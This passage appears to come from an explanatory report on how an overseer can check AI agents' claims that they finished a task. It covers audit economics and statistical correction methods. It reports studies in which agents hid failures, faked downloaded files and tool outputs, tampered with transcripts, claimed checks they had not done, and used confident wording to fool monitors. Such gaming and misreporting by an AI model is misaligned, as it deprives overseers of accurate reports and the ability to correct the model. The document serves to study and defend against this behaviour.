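Files that the agent selects are somewhat better evidence than its word, unless it made them up. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken. When the agents had to download a file but had no download tool, they hid the failure in 72% of cases on average, and in 22% they wrote the file themselves and passed it off as the download. When the file did not exist online, they hid the failure in 61% of cases and wrote a fake in 45%. An overseer who asked to see the download in those cases would have received a fake file with the right name. GPT-5 wrote no undisclosed fakes when the file did not exist online, which Guo and colleagues think is probably due to OpenAI's training against deception.

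Instructions helped only partly. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, the share of hidden failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the fixed answer format also lowered the share, by 23 to 40 percentage points. So an overseer who collects evidence on a form should include a box for "could not do this".

Genuine files can mislead too, if the agent chooses which ones to show. Suppose a faulty program passes an unreliable test half the time. An agent that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one genuine pass to show. In a music task described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the songs it had added and left out the removals it had abandoned. The right file may also have the wrong contents. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, this kind of error accounted for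 41% to 58% of false completion claims, depending on the model. Agents often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned without an error.

Logs are harder for an agent to shape when the system records them. *AgentDecept* also describes an agent that made up tool outputs and return numbers for a parcel after the real calls had failed. The system's own log would have exposed this, just as transcripts exposed files that agents hadn't read in OverclaimBench. But the overseer has to keep the log where the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.

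Somebody also has to read the logs, and language models did this badly in Advani's tests. Five models looked for false claims in the customer-service transcripts, and the best setup had an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the models the full task specification did not help, nor did removing everything the agent had written. They tended to treat confident wording as a sign of success, and on AppWorld they did the same with long sequences of actions. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new customer-service tasks. Current models may do better than the judges Advani used, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind them.

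A test is stronger evidence if the agent did not write it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 programming tasks that an agent running on Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In one case, the agent compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the design it was testing, found no differences, and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. The grader rejected the output after comparing it with a reference image that the agent had never seen. The agent had run a check, but against a standard it had made itself, so the overseer has to supply the standard.

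Evidence is hardest for an agent to shape when somebody else repeats the check without relying on the agent's account. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and claimed success in 82% and 71% of their failed episodes, respectively. A fresh model that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of those claims without looking again. These figures don't show how often the fresh model would have rejected good work. False claims were less common in another robot test, *CodeActionBench* (2026), at 15% to 34% of failed attempts, partly because many attempts hit a budget limit before the agent made any claim.

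A second check, like a second agent's agreement, adds most when its errors are independent of the first's. If agent A's work also passes a second, independent test that is as good as the first, the estimate rises from 88% to 97%.

### When silence is bad news

An agent can claim anything, but it can show a genuine test log only if it has one. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, calls this hard information, which a firm may withhold but cannot falsify. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that the holder may gain nothing by withholding such information.

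Suppose every agent has a log that proves its chance of success, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each agent tries to get the highest estimate it can. If the overseer rated silent agents at 50%, the average, every agent above 50% would show its log. The silent ones would then average 25%, so every agent above 25% would show its log too. This continues until only an agent with no chance of success has nothing to gain by showing its log, so the overseer can assume that a silent agent has no chance. In the earlier example of repeated refitting, agents with the same goal made their reports worthless because they could exaggerate without penalty.

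The argument breaks down if a log may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a test server that was down. Dye (1985) analysed this case for companies. If a share u of agents has no log, and the overseer can't tell which, the others hide their logs below this cut-off:

cut-off = (√u − u) ÷ (1 − u)

The cut-off is also the overseer's best estimate for a silent agent.

| Agents with no log | Cut-off and estimate after silence | Share of silent agents that are hiding a log |
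|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 20% | 31% | 55% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |

This hurts honest agents that have no log to show. When 20% of agents have no log, the overseer rates those agents at 31%, although they succeed half of the time on average. Agents can also withhold bad results when showing evidence has a drawback for them, as in a model by Verrecchia (1983). If showing a log hurts an agent as much as a 10-point drop in the overseer's estimate, agents with success rates below 20% stay silent.

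The overseer can leave agents fewer excuses for missing evidence by having her own system run the tests and save the log, including any record that the server was down. She also needs to check some of the reports that arrive without evidence. The theory assumes that an agent aims for a high estimate of its work and takes into account that missing evidence will count against it. But an agent that omitted its log by mistake may have done good work, and she can find out how often that happens only by checking.

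### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs 1 and catches every failure, and an undetected failure costs 10. If the corrected chance of success is p, leaving the work unchecked costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is more than 1 whenever p is below 90%, so the overseer should check. For a check that catches only some failures, the rule is:

check when p < 1 − cost of the check ÷ (share of failures caught × cost of an undetected failure)

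A check that catches half of the failures pays only below 80%.

The overseer should apply the rule to corrected numbers. Agent A's stated 90% is exactly at the threshold for checking, so if she believed it, it would make no difference on average whether she checked. At the corrected 60%, she loses 4 on average for each task she leaves unchecked, so she should check them all. B's 70% is also below the threshold, so she should check all of its work too.

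A signal that varies with the outcome lets her check only part of the work. In Advani's customer-service data, the agents completed 8,146 tasks and falsely claimed success on 616. If they also claimed success on everything they completed, 93% of their claims were true. Going by that average alone, she should check nothing, and failures would cost her 0.70 per task. Advani's word-frequency classifier can rank the claims from most to least suspicious. Applying its published results to the same costs gives:

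| Share of claims checked | False claims caught | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 51% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.28 |
| All | 100% | 1.00 |

Checking 20% of the claims instead of 10% is barely worthwhile. About 12% of the additional claims are false, so their chance of success is 88%, just below the 90% threshold. If the overseer had instead used the best language-model judge to choose which 10% to check, she would have caught 13% of the false claims at a cost of 0.71, slightly worse than checking nothing.

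The classifier needs training examples from the kind of work it will check. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to just under 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version back to about 0.8. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style fooled the classifiers and the judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, so an agent that learned to write that way could avoid detection.

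An overseer who checks only suspicious work also learns nothing about the rest, much as MARGIN's errors grew when it received only the chosen model's outcomes. She should check some of the other claims at random. Say she flags and checks 100 of 1,000 claims and finds 50 failures, then audits 50 of the remaining 900 at random and finds one. At that rate, the 900 would include 18 failures, bringing the total to 68. But with only one failure in the random sample, the number among the 900 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to nearly 100.

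### Estimating how much of a large job is finished

Sometimes the overseer only needs to know how much of a job is finished. Suppose a thousand agents each report "done" on one part of a large job. She checks 100 parts at random and finds that 62 are finished. She can estimate that 62% of all the parts are finished, plus or minus 9.5 points at 95% confidence, or between 525 and 715 parts. The true margin is a little smaller because she has checked a tenth of the parts. With 100,000 agents, 100 audits would still give a margin of about 9.5 points.

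This estimate doesn't rely on the agents' honesty or on any record of past versions, but the sample must be random, the check must be sound, and the agents must not know in advance which parts she will pick. Like a discount factor, the estimate doesn't show which of the unchecked parts are unfinished.

### Adding the reports nobody audited

The audit ignores 900 reports that cost her nothing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such cheap predictions together with a small number of checked outcomes:

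estimate = average report over all tasks − average of (report − outcome) over the audited tasks

Suppose the agents also state their confidence, which averages 85% over the whole job and 83% over the audited parts. Since 62% of the audited parts were finished, those reports were 21 points too high on average. The estimate for the whole job is therefore 85 − 21 = 64%. This is higher than 62% because the audit happened to draw parts the agents were slightly less confident about.

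The method gives the correct answer on average, however biased the reports are, because the audit measures the bias on the same job. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the method to survey statisticians in the 1970s, who called it a difference estimator.

How much the unaudited reports help depends on the correlation ρ between reports and outcomes. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when unaudited reports greatly outnumber audits and are weighted optimally, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The number of audits needed for a given precision is multiplied by the same factor.

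| Correlation of reports with outcomes | Variance saved | Margin with 100 audits | Audits for a margin of 9.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.5 points | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 9.3 points | 96 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8.2 points | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 6.8 points | 51 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 4.1 points | 19 |

With only nine unaudited reports for each audit, as here, the savings are about a tenth smaller. If every agent only says "done", the reports don't vary, so there are no savings. The formula then gives 100 − 38 = 62%, the same as the audit alone.

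Agents' stated confidence may not reduce the variance by much more. The GPT reviewers in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.58. If confidence follows one bell curve among successes and another among failures, and 62% of tasks succeed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, which reduces the variance by 2%. Run length had an AUROC of 0.96 on Matsnev's household chores, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.77 and reduce the variance by more than half. An overseer can put any easily collected signal into the formula in place of the report, and should choose the one that best predicts outcomes.

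The original formula gives every report its full weight, which can increase the variance of the estimate. With a correlation of 0.2 and widely spread reports (a standard deviation of 30 points), the variance would be about 13% higher than with the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the reports by a weight estimated from the audited tasks, about 0.32 in this example. According to the paper, the resulting estimate always improves on one from the audited tasks alone.

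That promise holds only with many audits. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that the audits have to estimate both the success rate and the weight, and that a poor estimate of the weight adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, *PPI++* helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits. That threshold is 0.10 for 100 audits and 0.24 for 20, so a correlation of 0.2 would reduce error slightly with 100 audits but increase it slightly with 20. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same audits for both estimates tends to make the stated margin of error too narrow. Splitting the audits in half and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the threshold to 0.14 for 100 audits.

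### Correcting a yes-or-no reporter

An overseer might hope to skip the new audit and correct the share of agents that say "done", using what she knows of their past errors. Rogan and Gladen (1978) worked out how to do this for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. For agents, the formula is:

true share finished = (share saying "done" − share saying it after failures) ÷ (share saying it after successes − share saying it after failures)

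Suppose agents say "done" after 99% of successes and 95% of failures, so the formula divides by 0.04. If 97% of the agents say "done", the estimated success rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 50%. If 98% do, it is 75%, and if all do, it is an impossible 125%. An error of one percentage point in the observed share therefore moves the estimate by 25 points. With a thousand agents, chance alone makes the observed share uncertain by about one point either way, so the estimate is less precise than one from a dozen or so audits.

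Errors in the two past rates matter as much. If agents actually say "done" after 96% of failures, an observed 97% means 33% of the work is finished, not 50%. Suppose the overseer estimates both rates from her 100 audits and applies the formula to the other 900 reports. By a standard approximation, her margin of error is roughly 80 percentage points either way, compared with 9.5 if she uses the audit result directly.

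The correction works much better for a reporter that often recognises failure. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw scores are too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It recognised 87% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others. The table compares these judges with the agents above. The last column shows how much the reports, given the best weight, would reduce variance if the true share were 62%.

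| Reporter | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no | Effect of a one-point error | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on their own work | 99% | 95% | 25 points | 2% |
| Judge in the example by Lee and colleagues | 90% | 30% | 1.7 points | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 matching comments | 87% | 3% | 1.2 points | 67% |

An overseer would learn far more from a mediocre independent judge than from the agents' reports on their own work, provided she has checked the judge's verdicts against real outcomes.

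She needs examples of both kinds to do that. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three checked examples of titles that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten examples of each kind first, then spending the remaining checks on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

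A judge that rarely raises an alarm is also hard to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes judges of customer transactions that found about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. One reported no defects in live use, and no formula can estimate the true defect rate from zero alarms. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the true share of defective cases could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates.

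Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the checked examples come from the same work as the rest. Lee and colleagues reply that the checked examples often come from different work. If the overseer checks their example judge on work that is right half of the time, the judge accepts 60% of it, which is 10 points too high. She then uses the judge on easier work that is right 80% of the time, and it accepts 78%. Subtracting 10 points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true rate, (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 80%.

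That advantage lasts only while the judge's error rates stay the same on the new work, and they may not. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction becomes inaccurate if a labelling model errs more on high-risk material than on the examples used to check it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates can depend on whose answers the judge is grading. On biology questions, one judge was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one when Qwen 2.5 had written them, but only 9 points more likely when Gemma 3 had. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the worse model look better, and in one biology comparison it did so with high apparent confidence. An overseer comparing two agents, or two versions of one agent, should therefore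 audit some work from each.
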